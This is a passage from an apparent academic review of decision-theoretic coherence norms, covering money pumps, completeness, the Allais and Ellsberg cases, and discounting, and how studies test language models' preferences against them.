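Filipović uses a case like this against Broome. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but knows that if he turned down the mountains he would spend the day at home watching a documentary about them and feel silly. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to divide the outcome, it is hard to say why Herb's hatred isn't. But if feeling silly isn't a good enough reason, Maurice may wonder why he should follow a rule that ignores something he minds. Broome's theory seems to need a list of permitted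 feelings, which nobody has.

The philosopher James Dreier proposed a check that doesn't need such a list. Once Maurice divides staying at home into two outcomes, transitivity requires him to prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face this choice, because for him turning down the mountains is always cowardly, but he can imagine it. If he says he would still go mountaineering, cowardice doesn't explain his cycle. We could check the dinner guest in a similar way by telling him there is a full crate of apples in the kitchen. If he was only being polite, he should now take the last apple in the basket.

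Filipović objects that Herb could pass Dreier's check by having suitable imaginary preferences, such as preferring "Fiat instead of Renault" to Volkswagen. This is a good objection if the aim is to say which preferences are rational. A researcher who finds a cycle in a language model's answers usually has the more modest aim of finding out whether the model was responding to something she left out of the description. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much that an agent with strange but stable values would pass.

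Maurice can lose money even when the redescription is legitimate. Suppose he has a ticket for a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to swap it for a trip to Rome, and a little more to swap Rome for staying at home. The trader then offers him the mountains again. Staying at home is now cowardly because he could go mountaineering instead, so he pays to get his ticket back. He ends up with the same ticket and less money, though his preferences were transitive throughout on the finer description.

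Broome thinks the trader is cheating, because the last offer makes what Maurice already has worse, as if someone stole his shirt and then sold it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader knows nothing that Maurice doesn't, so transitivity has failed to protect Maurice, although money-pump arguments imply that it would. Both seem right. Maurice's preferences are consistent and a trader can still exploit them, so a successful money pump doesn't show how to describe the options.

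Filipović would rather describe options as things a person can choose or trade regardless of the alternatives, and accept that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences. Transitivity would then be required only in some domains. But someone would still have to specify those domains, which seems hard to do without knowing what people in each domain reasonably care about.

### Policies and choices

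The dinner guest's choices vary, but he may be following a single rule. Arkes and colleagues suggest that the rule could be to take the last item of food only when everyone else has had at least one. A guest following this rule leaves the last apple early in the evening, takes it later, and takes one of two apples at any time.

Another guest, by contrast, has two rules, never to take the last of anything and never to let food go to waste. His policy is inconsistent because the rules give him incompatible instructions whenever one apple is left, and he follows whichever rule comes to mind first. Over a single dinner, the two guests might make the same choices.

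As with the foraging animal, Arkes and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show whether the chooser is rational, and that the observer needs a theory of the values or strategies behind them. This is convincing when the observer has seen only a few choices. With a longer record, an observer could tell the two guests apart by repeatedly offering each a last apple after everyone else has eaten. The first would take it every time and the second only sometimes. Experiments like this are easy to run on a language model. But the observer has to know something about table manners to think of varying whether the others have eaten.

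A consistent policy isn't enough to show that a chooser has coherent preferences, since a model that always answered "A" would have a consistent policy. To credit a model with preferences about outcomes, a researcher has to find a policy that depends on the outcomes and decide which other features of the question it may reasonably depend on.

### Who is choosing when a model answers

For a language model, many of the relevant circumstances are in the prompt. A prompt can change the situation, for example by saying a client will retire next year. It can change the model's role, by telling it to answer as an economist. It can change who seems to be asking, as when a request for a film recommendation reads as though a child wrote it. A model that recommends a horror film to an adult and a cartoon to a child has reversed its ranking of the two films, but it has probably followed a single sensible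 policy.

Andrews's advice to test consistency only within one fixed role deals with part of this problem. In one of his examples, the model is given the role of a weather forecaster, and its probabilities have to fit together within that role. But he still counts violations that arise because the same problem is put in different words, or in the same words in a different order. His distinction between changes of role and changes of wording is similar to Broome's.

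This view looks right for most preferences, since a retiree and a young gambler can reasonably want different portfolios. It is less clearly right for beliefs, because the chance of rain tomorrow doesn't depend on whether a forecaster or a farmer is estimating it. If a model gave 70% in one role and 30% in the other, with the same information in both prompts, at least one answer would misrepresent the evidence. The difference is justified only if the role changes what the character would know, as the role of a medieval farmer would.

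Fixing a role also doesn't guarantee consistency within it. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave OpenAI's o1-mini a budget test modelled on the one Chen and colleagues used. Wen wrote the role into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the questions, and began each round in a fresh conversation. Each version of the model was given 100 sets of 25 questions. The table reports Afriat's index, on which 1 is a perfect score.

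| Role | GARP violations | Average efficiency index |
|---|---|---|
| No specialty | 99 | 0.916 |
| No specialty, new version | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |

Wen concludes that specialisation conflicts with economic rationality, and suggests that the specialists follow the norms of their field at the expense of general economic principles. The index does fall sharply in both specialist roles, but the biotechnology expert had fewer violations than the first version without a specialty. The counts appear to be out of 100 sets. If so, most sets contained a violation whatever the role, and the specialist roles made the violations more severe without clearly making them more common.

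The specialists' scores are also surprisingly low. Two purchases could bring the index down to 0.1 if a shopper spent everything on a good that cost ten times as much as the other, then, after the prices swapped, spent everything on the other good, which was now the expensive one. There is no obvious reason why playing an economist would make a model shop like this, so the software may have recorded the answers incorrectly. Wen also compares the specialists with GPT-3.5, using figures from Chen and colleagues, but this comparison changes the model as well as the role. Wen gives GPT-3.5 an index of 0.873, while Chen and colleagues reported averages above 0.997.

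Other kinds of role seem to matter much less. Chen and colleagues varied the gender, age, education and minority status of the person GPT-3.5 was supposed to be, and its consistency scores stayed about the same. Wen's experiment is some evidence that a role can lower compliance with GARP, but researchers would need to repeat it on other models to learn how large or general the effect is.

All of these tests require attributing a set of answers to one decision-maker, and with a language model it isn't obvious who or what that decision-maker is. One candidate is the trained network that produces every answer. By this standard, a model that can play both a cautious retiree and a reckless gambler has contradictory preferences about risk. That seems too harsh, since an actor who plays a miser one night and a spendthrift the next doesn't have contradictory views about money.

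Another candidate is the character the model is playing. Judging the character fits Andrews's advice, but it changes what the test measures. If a prompt tells a model to answer as an ordinary shopper, a good portrayal should include some of an ordinary shopper's inconsistencies. According to Wen's figures, the people in Chen and colleagues' experiment averaged 0.96 on the index, so a model that scored a perfect 1 would be slightly too rational for an accurate portrayal. A low score is ambiguous, because the model may be playing a consistent person badly or an inconsistent person well.

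The third candidate for the chooser is a single conversation. Within a conversation, the model can read its earlier answers, so it's reasonable to expect later ones to be consistent with them. But Mazeika and colleagues sampled every answer independently, as if each came from a separate conversation. If each conversation were a separate chooser, each would have made only one choice, which would leave nothing to compare for consistency. Their results can show coherence or incoherence only if the chooser lasts across conversations.

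A chat model given no role in the prompt is arguably still playing one, because companies train these models to answer as a helpful assistant. A utility function fitted to the assistant's answers may therefore describe only the assistant. To attribute a preference to the underlying model, a researcher could look for one that persists across roles that give no reason for it. Suppose a model favours one company's products when playing a retiree, a grocery shopper and an economist, though no prompt mentions the company. The roles would not explain this, so the preference more plausibly belongs to the model.

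## Which axioms a rational agent must obey

After settling whose choices they are judging, researchers must decide which axioms to apply. Nearly all defenders of coherence reject cyclic preferences. But some think a rational agent may leave certain options unranked, give extra weight to the worst outcome of a gamble, or avoid bets with unknown odds.

### Completeness

Suppose an AI system can spend a charity's money on a clinic (A) or a library (B). It doesn't prefer either, but it doesn't regard them as equally good. It prefers A to A−, the same clinic with $100 less in its budget. But it has no preference between A− and B, because $100 is too little to settle a choice between a clinic and a library.

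The system starts with A, and a trader offers to swap A for B, and then B for A−. Neither swap goes against the system's preferences, but if it accepts both, it loses $100 for nothing. Its preferences allow this loss but don't require it, because it could just as well refuse either swap. By contrast, the academic with cyclic preferences over contracts wanted every trade she made.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley relies on this difference in arguing that, contrary to a common claim about advanced AI, no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk dominated choices. (A choice is dominated if another available choice is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none.) Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem are about which preferences a utility function can represent, and have no bearing on losses. Dutch book arguments do involve losses,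 because a Dutch book is a set of bets at an agent's own stated odds that loses it money whatever happens, but they constrain only the agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem from statistics does connect undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Money pumps also connect the axioms with losses, but Thornley seems to be right that they are arguments with disputable premises rather than theorems. It is harder to say whether the money pump for completeness is a good argument.

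Thornley thinks the system can avoid the money pump by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After swapping the clinic for the library, it would refuse the clinic with $100 less, because it has already given up the clinic without that loss. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred that option to the library. Thornley argues that this holds generally for an agent that has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming and reasons backward from the last one. An agent with cyclic preferences, however, can avoid the pump only by refusing a trade it wants.

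In online comments on a proposal of this kind, Gustafsson replies that the rule gives the system no good reason to refuse A−. When the trader offers A−, the full clinic is no longer available, and the system doesn't prefer the library to A−. He sees no reason why an unavailable option should affect the choice. He also points out that an agent can avoid these losses just as well by having complete preferences, so the wish to avoid them doesn't favour the rule.

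In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he also constructs a scheme that is meant to force the loss. The system again starts with the full clinic, and it knows that these offers are coming:

1. It can pay $100 to keep the clinic and end the offers.
2. If it refuses, it can pay $200 to keep the clinic and end the offers.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap the clinic for the library at no charge.
4. If it refuses once more, it can swap the clinic for the library with $100 less, or keep the clinic.

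At the last offer, the system might choose either option. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with the poorer library, and could not lead to anything it prefers to the full library. So it would cautiously take the library at the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the library and the clinic with $200 less, and again the system might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost it $200, and could not lead to anything it prefers to the clinic with $100 less. So it pays $100, although it could have kept the full clinic for free.

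This works only if the system can't rely on itself to avoid the bad options later. Under Thornley's rule it can, because a system that has refused to pay $100 won't then pay $200, and one that has refused the full library won't then accept the poorer one. Gustafsson again responds that options the agent has given up shouldn't matter, and he sees no reason why this principle should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. But Thornley is trying to predict whether advanced AI will have complete preferences, so it is enough that a system could follow the rule and lose nothing by it, even if Gustafsson is right about what rationality requires.

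The rule has a drawback for anyone who wants a system's preferences to stay incomplete. As the system turns down more options, the rule excludes more of its later choices, so it increasingly acts as if it had a complete ranking. Thornley accepts this but expects the process to take a long time or never finish. A language model that starts every conversation afresh has the opposite problem, because it can't apply the rule to an offer it doesn't remember refusing.

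### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how AI will behave. But he doubts that advanced AI will be immune to every money pump. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even if every member's preferences are transitive, yet companies survive fierce competition. People can also exploit an AI by lying to it or using information it lacks, and these methods work just as well on an agent that maximises expected utility.

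Making a system immune to exploitation also has drawbacks. Developers could put the same effort into making it better at something else, and perfect consistency across finely described options can take too much computation. Bales expects the pressure on AI systems to move them only closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet and those where exploitation is a serious risk. If so, even a very capable model might give inconsistent answers to questions about kayaks and asteroid strikes.

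There isn't even a true money pump against agents that violate continuity. An agent that won't accept any risk of a catastrophe might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of it, and would also pay a penny to remove a 0.01% risk, but each payment does reduce the risk. Gustafsson thinks that paying a fixed price for an arbitrarily small change in risk is irrational, but he admits that this principle may be less plausible than the one behind his other arguments. Bales replies that a system which assigns infinite disvalue to some outcome might behave this way.

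### What a forced choice can't distinguish

If a researcher makes the charity's system choose between the clinic and the library, it might pick each half the time, as an indifferent system would. Mazeika and colleagues would then give both systems the same low confidence score, although only the charity's system has a gap in its preferences and so violates completeness.

Researchers can try to distinguish indifference from a preference gap by improving one option slightly. An indifferent system should then prefer the improved option, whereas a system with a gap may still have no preference. But random variation in a model's answers makes this hard to see. If the square root of the summed variances in the Thurstonian formula is 0.6 and the improvement raises the clinic's mean utility by 0.03, an indifferent model would choose the clinic 52% of the time instead of 50%. A researcher would need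 thousands of answers to detect that difference reliably. A better test would use an improvement so large that the model nearly always picks the improved clinic over the original. If the model still splits its answers evenly between the improved clinic and the library, a gap is a more plausible explanation than indifference.

Forced choice can also make a gap in a system's preferences look like a cycle. Suppose the system arbitrarily picks the clinic over the library, then arbitrarily picks the library over an improved clinic. It also picks the improved clinic over the original, this time because it prefers it. The researcher would record a cycle, though only the last choice expressed a preference. Arbitrary choices could explain some of the reversals that Ajayi and colleagues found when they strengthened an option.

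Allowing a model to decline helps only if it can recognise when declining is appropriate. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models information about preferences and asked which of two bundles ranked higher. In one follow-up test, the two models almost never said they couldn't decide when the information didn't settle the question, although that was the correct reply. They correctly answered every matched question that the information did settle, so the task wasn't simply too hard. Writing the preferences out in ordinary language made no difference.

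These questions were about preferences supplied in the prompt, and the models may treat their own preferences differently. The models that Mahajan and colleagues tested often replied that two abstract values were equal or that it depends, so how readily a model declines to choose seems to vary greatly with the kind of question.

Tak and colleagues count a refusal to compare as a violation of completeness, so a model with gaps in its preferences can improve its score by answering arbitrarily, provided it gives the same answer with the options in either order. Buchanan and Foster count any labelled reply as complete, so the near-perfect completeness they report for most of their models doesn't rule out gaps either.

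### Independence and the Allais gambles

The economist Maurice Allais proposed the best-known counterexample to independence, which uses four gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 because they don't want to risk losing a certain $1 million. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because they will probably get nothing either way and $5 million is a much bigger prize. But the two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both gambles in each pair share, which yields $1 million in gambles 1 and 2 and nothing in gambles 3 and 4. By independence, this shared part shouldn't affect the ranking.

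No utilities can account for both preferences. Set the utility of nothing at 0. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 requires

u($1m) > 0.89·u($1m) + 0.10·u($5m), so 0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m)

and preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 requires exactly the reverse, 0.10·u($5m) > 0.11·u($1m).

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks such preferences can be rational. In her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that utilities and probabilities leave something open, namely how much an agent should care about a gamble's worse outcomes compared with its better ones. She adds a function r to represent this. For a gamble with outcomes ordered from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, the risk-weighted value is

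u(x₁) + r(P₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

where Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The agent starts with the utility it is sure to get, then adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the chance of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements count for less, so the agent is cautious.

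Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2.

| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0000 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities would choose gambles 2 and 4, but the cautious agent chooses 1 and 4, as many people do. She follows one stable rule, so an observer who knew her r and her utilities could predict her choices between other gambles.

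Gustafsson replies with a money pump. Suppose this agent holds a ticket for a coin toss that gives her gamble 3 on heads and gamble 2 on tails. After the toss, a trader will offer to charge her $2 to swap gamble 3 for gamble 4, or gamble 2 for gamble 1. She would accept either swap. Before the toss, the trader offers not to propose the swap if she pays $1.

If she refuses, she can expect to end up with a coin toss between gambles 4 and 1, minus $2. That gives her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, the same chances as her original ticket. Paying $1 now gets her those chances more cheaply, so she pays, although she could have kept the ticket for free by refusing every offer. Even a very cautious agent should prefer losing $1 to losing $2 when everything else is the same.

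One way to escape is resolute choice, in which an agent makes a plan and sticks to it. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, cite Buchak among those who use it to answer arguments of this kind. The agent would plan to refuse all the offers, but sticking to that plan after the toss would mean refusing a swap she wants. Thornley's rule never requires an agent to do that, so resolute choice is harder to defend here than in the case of the clinic and the library.

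She could also say that the gambles have been badly described. Getting nothing from gamble 2 means having turned down a certain million, which may feel much worse than getting nothing from gamble 4. If those are different outcomes, her preferences don't violate independence. For a model that chooses on a client's behalf, this defence works only if the client would feel the difference.

Tak and colleagues told the models to maximise monetary gain, so these defences are less relevant to the independence violations in their study. Gamble 2 has an expected value of $1.39 million, and gamble 1 only $1 million. Choosing gamble 1 under that instruction would be hard to defend as reasonable caution, though a model might have interpreted the instruction as a request to secure the money.

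Buchanan and Foster found that "independence of irrelevant alternatives" was the axiom satisfied least well across all their models. This axiom concerns adding options to a menu, so the result doesn't show how models would handle the Allais gambles. The violations were largest in models with a strong bias toward one label or position, and may reflect the format of the questions more than attitudes to risk.

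### Bets with unknown odds

The Allais gambles have known probabilities, but often an agent doesn't know the odds. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet on a colour pays $100 if the ball drawn from the urn is that colour. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn, whether the bet is on red or black. No single probability explains this, because red and black can't both have less than a 50% chance of being drawn from the unknown urn.

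Elga and Gustafsson call people with such preferences ambiguity-averse. Their money pump needs weaker assumptions than earlier money pumps. They start by considering what the agent would prefer if she learned whether the balls drawn from the two urns had the same colour.

If the colours match, the two red tickets pay in exactly the same circumstances, so she has no reason to prefer either. The same is true of the two black tickets. If the colours differ, there are two possibilities:

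- She regards the red ticket on the unknown urn as at least as good as the red ticket on the known urn. Then whatever she learns, she will no longer prefer the known urn for red, although she does now.
- She prefers the red ticket on the known urn. But when the colours differ, that ticket pays exactly when the black ticket on the unknown urn does, and the red ticket on the unknown urn pays exactly when the black ticket on the known urn does. So she must now prefer the unknown urn for black. Whatever she learns, she will no longer prefer the known urn for black, although she does now.

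In either case, she can foresee losing one of her current preferences. Suppose it is the one about red. She holds a red ticket on the known urn that carries a $1 charge. If she waits, she will learn whether the colours match, and can then swap her ticket for a red ticket on the unknown urn with no charge. She knows she would swap whatever she learned. But for now she prefers a red ticket on the known urn, even with a $2 charge, to one on the unknown urn with no charge. So she pays an extra $1 to avoid both the information and the offer, although she could have kept her ticket without paying it.

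The argument assumes that the agent's preferences are complete. Some theories hold that an agent facing unknown odds has gaps in her preferences. Against those theories, Elga and Gustafsson rely on Gustafsson's earlier money-pump arguments for completeness. If Thornley's rule defeats those arguments, an agent can have such gaps and still avoid the loss. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that there are many objections to inferring that an agent is irrational because she can be exploited.

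Their medical example makes ambiguity aversion look less reasonable than the urns do. A patient can choose a well-studied procedure with a 50% chance of a cure, or one of two new procedures, exactly one of which would cure her. Failure means immediate death in every case. She may prefer the well-studied procedure to either new one. But tossing a coin to choose between the new ones would also give her a 50% chance of a cure, so it is hard to see what she gains by avoiding them.

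Outside such simplified examples, an agent can have better reasons to avoid unknown odds. The person selling tickets on the unknown urn may have filled it and may know which colour is rare. A language model that prefers the known urn could be allowing for that possibility, unless the question rules it out.

### Constancy over time

A further norm, beyond the four axioms, requires an agent's ranking of dated rewards to stay the same as the dates approach. Exponential discounting, which reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each month of delay, satisfies it. Hyperbolic discounting doesn't. In its simplest form, a reward of V that arrives after t months has a present value of

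V / (1 + kt)

where k sets how steeply the agent discounts. Suppose k is 0.5 a month, and the agent can have $100 or wait one month longer for $130.

| When the $100 arrives | Present value of $100 | Present value of $130 a month later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 100.00 | 86.67 | $100 |
| In 12 months | 14.29 | 17.33 | $130 |

The agent plans to wait for the $130, but changes its mind once the $100 is less than about 40 days away. It might pay a small fee today to swap $100 in a year for $130 in 13 months, then pay again a year later to swap back. An exponential discounter who valued $130 in a month at $86.67 today would choose the $100 whether it was a year away or available immediately.

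People often show reversals like this. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) quotes the psychologist George Ainslie, who reported that most adults would rather have $50 immediately than $100 in two years, but almost nobody prefers $50 in four years to $100 in six. A hyperbolic discount curve is one explanation. Another is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which the agent discounts exponentially but also reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate by a fixed proportion.

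Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the amount the model valued as highly as $1,000 now, then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to the results. GPT-4o's answers fitted the hyperbolic curve closely and the exponential curve poorly.

Across models, hyperbolic discounting fit better as MMLU scores rose (the correlation between score and fit error was −0.56), while exponential discounting fit worse (0.71). Mazeika and colleagues left models without consistent discount curves out of the main analysis, so this trend applies only to the rest. The more capable models had more transitive preferences and followed expected utility more closely, but they moved away from discounting at a constant rate. Anyone who reports that coherence increases with scale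 therefore has to say which norms they mean.

They emphasise instead that hyperbolic discounters give considerable weight to the distant future. With k at 0.5, a reward five years away keeps about 3% of its value. An exponential discounter with the same discount for the first month would value it at less than a billionth of the original.

Their experiment doesn't show that any model reverses its choices. One option was always $1,000 now, so they never tested whether the preference changed when both rewards were delayed. They also compared only two kinds of curve. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes an alternative, constant sensitivity, that has as many adjustable parameters as a common two-parameter version of hyperbolic discounting but can fit a wider range of patterns. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) likewise suggests that different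 functions may describe AI agents better than those used for people.

Even a perfect hyperbolic curve could come from an agent whose preferences never change. Suppose a model doesn't care about delay itself but thinks a promised payment may never arrive. The risk that the promise will fail is the same each month, but the model doesn't know how large it is. If its uncertainty about the monthly rate follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance that the promise survives for t months is exactly 1/(1 + kt). So the model can choose $100 now over $130 in a month, and $130 in 13 months over $100 in 12.

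But if both promises still hold after a year, the model has learned that the risk is probably low. It should now give the $130 promise a 93% chance of lasting another month, which makes waiting worth about $121, so it sticks to its plan. An agent that was simply impatient would take the $100. A researcher could distinguish the two by telling the model that a year has passed and both promises still hold, then offering the choice again.

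### The axioms with the widest support

The ban on cyclic preferences is the best supported of these norms. Gustafsson's money pump against cyclic preferences doesn't assume completeness, so it still works if Thornley is right about preference gaps, and an agent can avoid it only by refusing trades it wants. The money pump against the Allais preferences doesn't assume completeness either, but Buchak's theory gives those preferences a systematic rationale that cyclic preferences usually lack.

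Full transitivity requires more than avoiding cycles, and Gustafsson's arguments for the rest of it do assume completeness. In one of his examples, a coffee drinker who cares only about taste is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, because she can't taste the difference. But she prefers three lumps to one. That violates transitivity, although her preferences don't form a cycle. A language model asked about very similar outcomes could easily do the same, and it would be a mistake to treat this as seriously as a cycle of clear preferences.

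The evidence that a model's preferences are incoherent is strongest when the model repeatedly and clearly prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, even though the descriptions stay fixed and it can decline to choose. A model may also be making a mistake when it leaves two options unranked, makes the choices in the Allais paradox, avoids unknown odds or discounts the future hyperbolically. But a model with stable aims could do any of these things, so a researcher would need to know why the model made the choice before counting it as incoherent.

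## Random answers, option order and averaging

A language model that picks x over y only 60% of the time may still be coherent. Its preferences may be stable, with some randomness in its answers, or the preferences themselves may change from one answer to the next. To judge such answers, a researcher needs a version of transitivity that applies to probabilities. Psychologists use several, and the same answers can satisfy one and violate another.

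### Three probabilistic forms of transitivity

- One order, followed at least half the time: some ranking exists such that, in every pair, the model picks the higher-ranked option with a probability of at least 50%.
- One order, followed at least nine times in ten: the same, with 90% in place of 50%.
- A mixture of orders: each time it answers, the model in effect draws a ranking at random and picks whichever option is higher. Every ranking is transitive, and the odds of drawing each one are the same for every question.

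Suppose a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, each 60% of the time. Its majority choices form a cycle, so it fails the first two tests. But a mixture of orders explains its answers. Suppose a bag holds 15 slips, each with a ranking on it. Four have xyz, four have yzx, four have zxy, and one each has zyx, yxz and xzy. If the model draws a slip at random before each answer and follows its ranking, it will pick x over y 60% of the time, because x is above y on 9 of the 15 slips. The same is true of y over z and of z over x.

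Suppose the model picks x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time, and x over z 55% of the time. The ranking xyz agrees with all three majorities, so the model passes the first test, but no mixture of rankings fits its answers. If it drew a ranking at random for each answer, x would be above y in 90% of draws and y above z in 90%, so both would hold in at least 80%. In those draws x would also be above z, so the model would pick x over z at least 80% of the time.

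For three options, a mixture fits exactly when

P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) ≤ 2

and the same is true of the opposite cycle. The limit is 2 because a ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle. The sum is 1.8 in the first case and 2.25 in the second. A cycle of 60% majorities could therefore come from changing preferences, but a cycle of 70% majorities could not.

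The second and third tests also depend on the temperature setting, which changes the size of every majority but not its direction. At a temperature of 5, the second case's majorities of 90%, 90% and 55% become about 61%, 61% and 51%, so a mixture now fits. At a low enough temperature, any model with a majority ranking and no exact ties passes the nine-in-ten test.

### Moral choices in two orders

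In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) applied all three tests to five models. Each question described two misdeeds and asked which was morally worse. Every misdeed violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. For example, a boy throwing rocks at cows violates physical care, and a student copying a classmate's exam violates fairness.

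Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers wrote each pair with six groups of misdeeds, from the most severe to the least, and presented it in both orders. That gave 12 sets of 21 questions for each model. They read the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its first token, at a temperature of 1, instead of sampling answers.

| Model | One order, half the time | One order, nine in ten | Mixture of orders |
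|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Passing the first test in 36 of 60 sets is much better than chance. If a coin flip decided the majority in each pair, only 0.24% of sets would contain a ranking. The test is also strict, because one cycle among the 35 possible triples of principles is enough to fail it. In 15 of the 24 sets that failed, Wasson and colleagues list only one cycle.

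The effect of option order is more troubling. When the researchers reversed the order of the two misdeeds, 26 of the 30 pairs of sets produced a different ranking or different violations. Some of these changes were small, as in GPT-5.2's most severe group, where only two neighbouring principles, authority and sanctity, swapped places. But in Gemini's fifth group, the whole ranking reversed except for the order of one neighbouring pair. Gemini passed the first test in both orders, so a researcher who had used only one order would have found a perfectly transitive ranking.

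A model can even pass all three tests without reading the misdeeds. Suppose the questions always present the options in a fixed order of principles, with physical care before loyalty, for example. A model that always answers "1" will then produce that order as its ranking, and reversing the order will reverse the ranking. Gemini's answers in the fifth group look like a milder version of this.

Only four of the 30 comparisons gave the same result in both orders, and two of those were violations. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both had a cycle among the same three misdeeds: a staff member interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general saying he would never buy an American product. These cycles are better evidence of incoherence than most of the others, since option order doesn't explain them. A cycle of 51% majorities would hardly matter,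 though, so it would help to know how large the majorities were.

None of the models in Wasson and colleagues' study reasoned before answering, and the token a model favours at the start may not be the answer it would give after thinking. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning improves compliance with the axioms, so Wasson and colleagues may overstate how incoherent models are as people now use them. They also had to leave out Anthropic's Claude models, which don't provide token probabilities.

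### What averaging can create

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. After averaging, four of the five models passed the first test and the mixture test, but none passed the nine-in-ten test. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. Gemini had failed the mixture test in all 12 of its sets, but it passed once its probabilities were averaged.

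A small example shows how this can happen:

| | x over y | y over z | x over z | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 80% | 30% | x over y, y over z, z over x |
| Second set | 30% | 30% | 90% | y over x, z over y, x over z |
| Average | 60% | 55% | 60% | the ranking xyz |

Each set contains a cycle too strong for any mixture to fit, and the two cycles run in opposite directions. A mixture does fit the averages, which give a ranking that appears in neither set.

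Whether this average is misleading depends on how the two sets differ. Suppose both contain the same three options, but the researcher lists the pairs as x–y, y–z and z–x in the first set and reverses each pair in the second. The model has then favoured the first-listed option in every question. Averaging cancels the effect of position and leaves a weak leaning toward xyz, which may well be real. But if the two sets are about different misdeeds, the average is a ranking the model doesn't have for either.

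Wasson and colleagues averaged over option order and groups of misdeeds at once, so their result doesn't show how much of the new structure came from each. They call the averaged ranking an artifact and write that it matches none of the individual sets for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok. This is true of DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to the one they report for its fourth group of misdeeds, in both orders. Some of the agreement between models may also come from the misdeeds themselves, since people had rated the physical-care violations as worse than the loyalty violations in every group.

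The mixture test is especially easy to pass after averaging. If two sets of answers each fit a mixture, their average does too, and the average can fit even when one or both sets don't. Majority rankings, however, can be transitive in each set and cyclic in the average. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, a model picks x over y, y over z, and x over z with probabilities of 90%, 60% and 90% in one set, and 20%, 90% and 0% in another. Both sets are transitive, but the averages of 55%, 75% and 45% form a cycle.

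### Whether always picking the first option expresses indifference

Mazeika and colleagues combine the two orders of the same question, which is easier to defend than combining different questions. They argue that a model that answers "A" in both orders is expressing indifference, like a person who has to pick something and doesn't care which. When they offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. But it chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in both orders. They also found that averaging over the two orders made fitted utilities much better at predicting the choices of a wide range of models.

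The better fit is weak evidence for their interpretation. A utility function has no term for position, so removing the effect of position should improve the fit whether position breaks ties or overrides real preferences. The car example is more persuasive because it shows that position decides only when the options are fairly close in value. Still, if a model prefers more money to less, there is only one amount at which it can be exactly indifferent between the money and the car. If GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders when the choice was between the car and $3,500, at least one of the two results could not be due to indifference.

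Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, offer a way to separate tie-breaking from distortion. They ask a model to compare two options in both orders, first at a temperature of 0, where it nearly always gives its most probable answer, and then many times at a temperature of 1. They distinguish three results:

- A preference is robust if the model picks the same option in both orders at temperature 0, and also picks it more than half the time at temperature 1.
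- A preference is fragile if position decides at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 the model picks one option more than half the time across both orders.
- The model is indifferent if position decides at temperature 0 and the options come out even at temperature 1.

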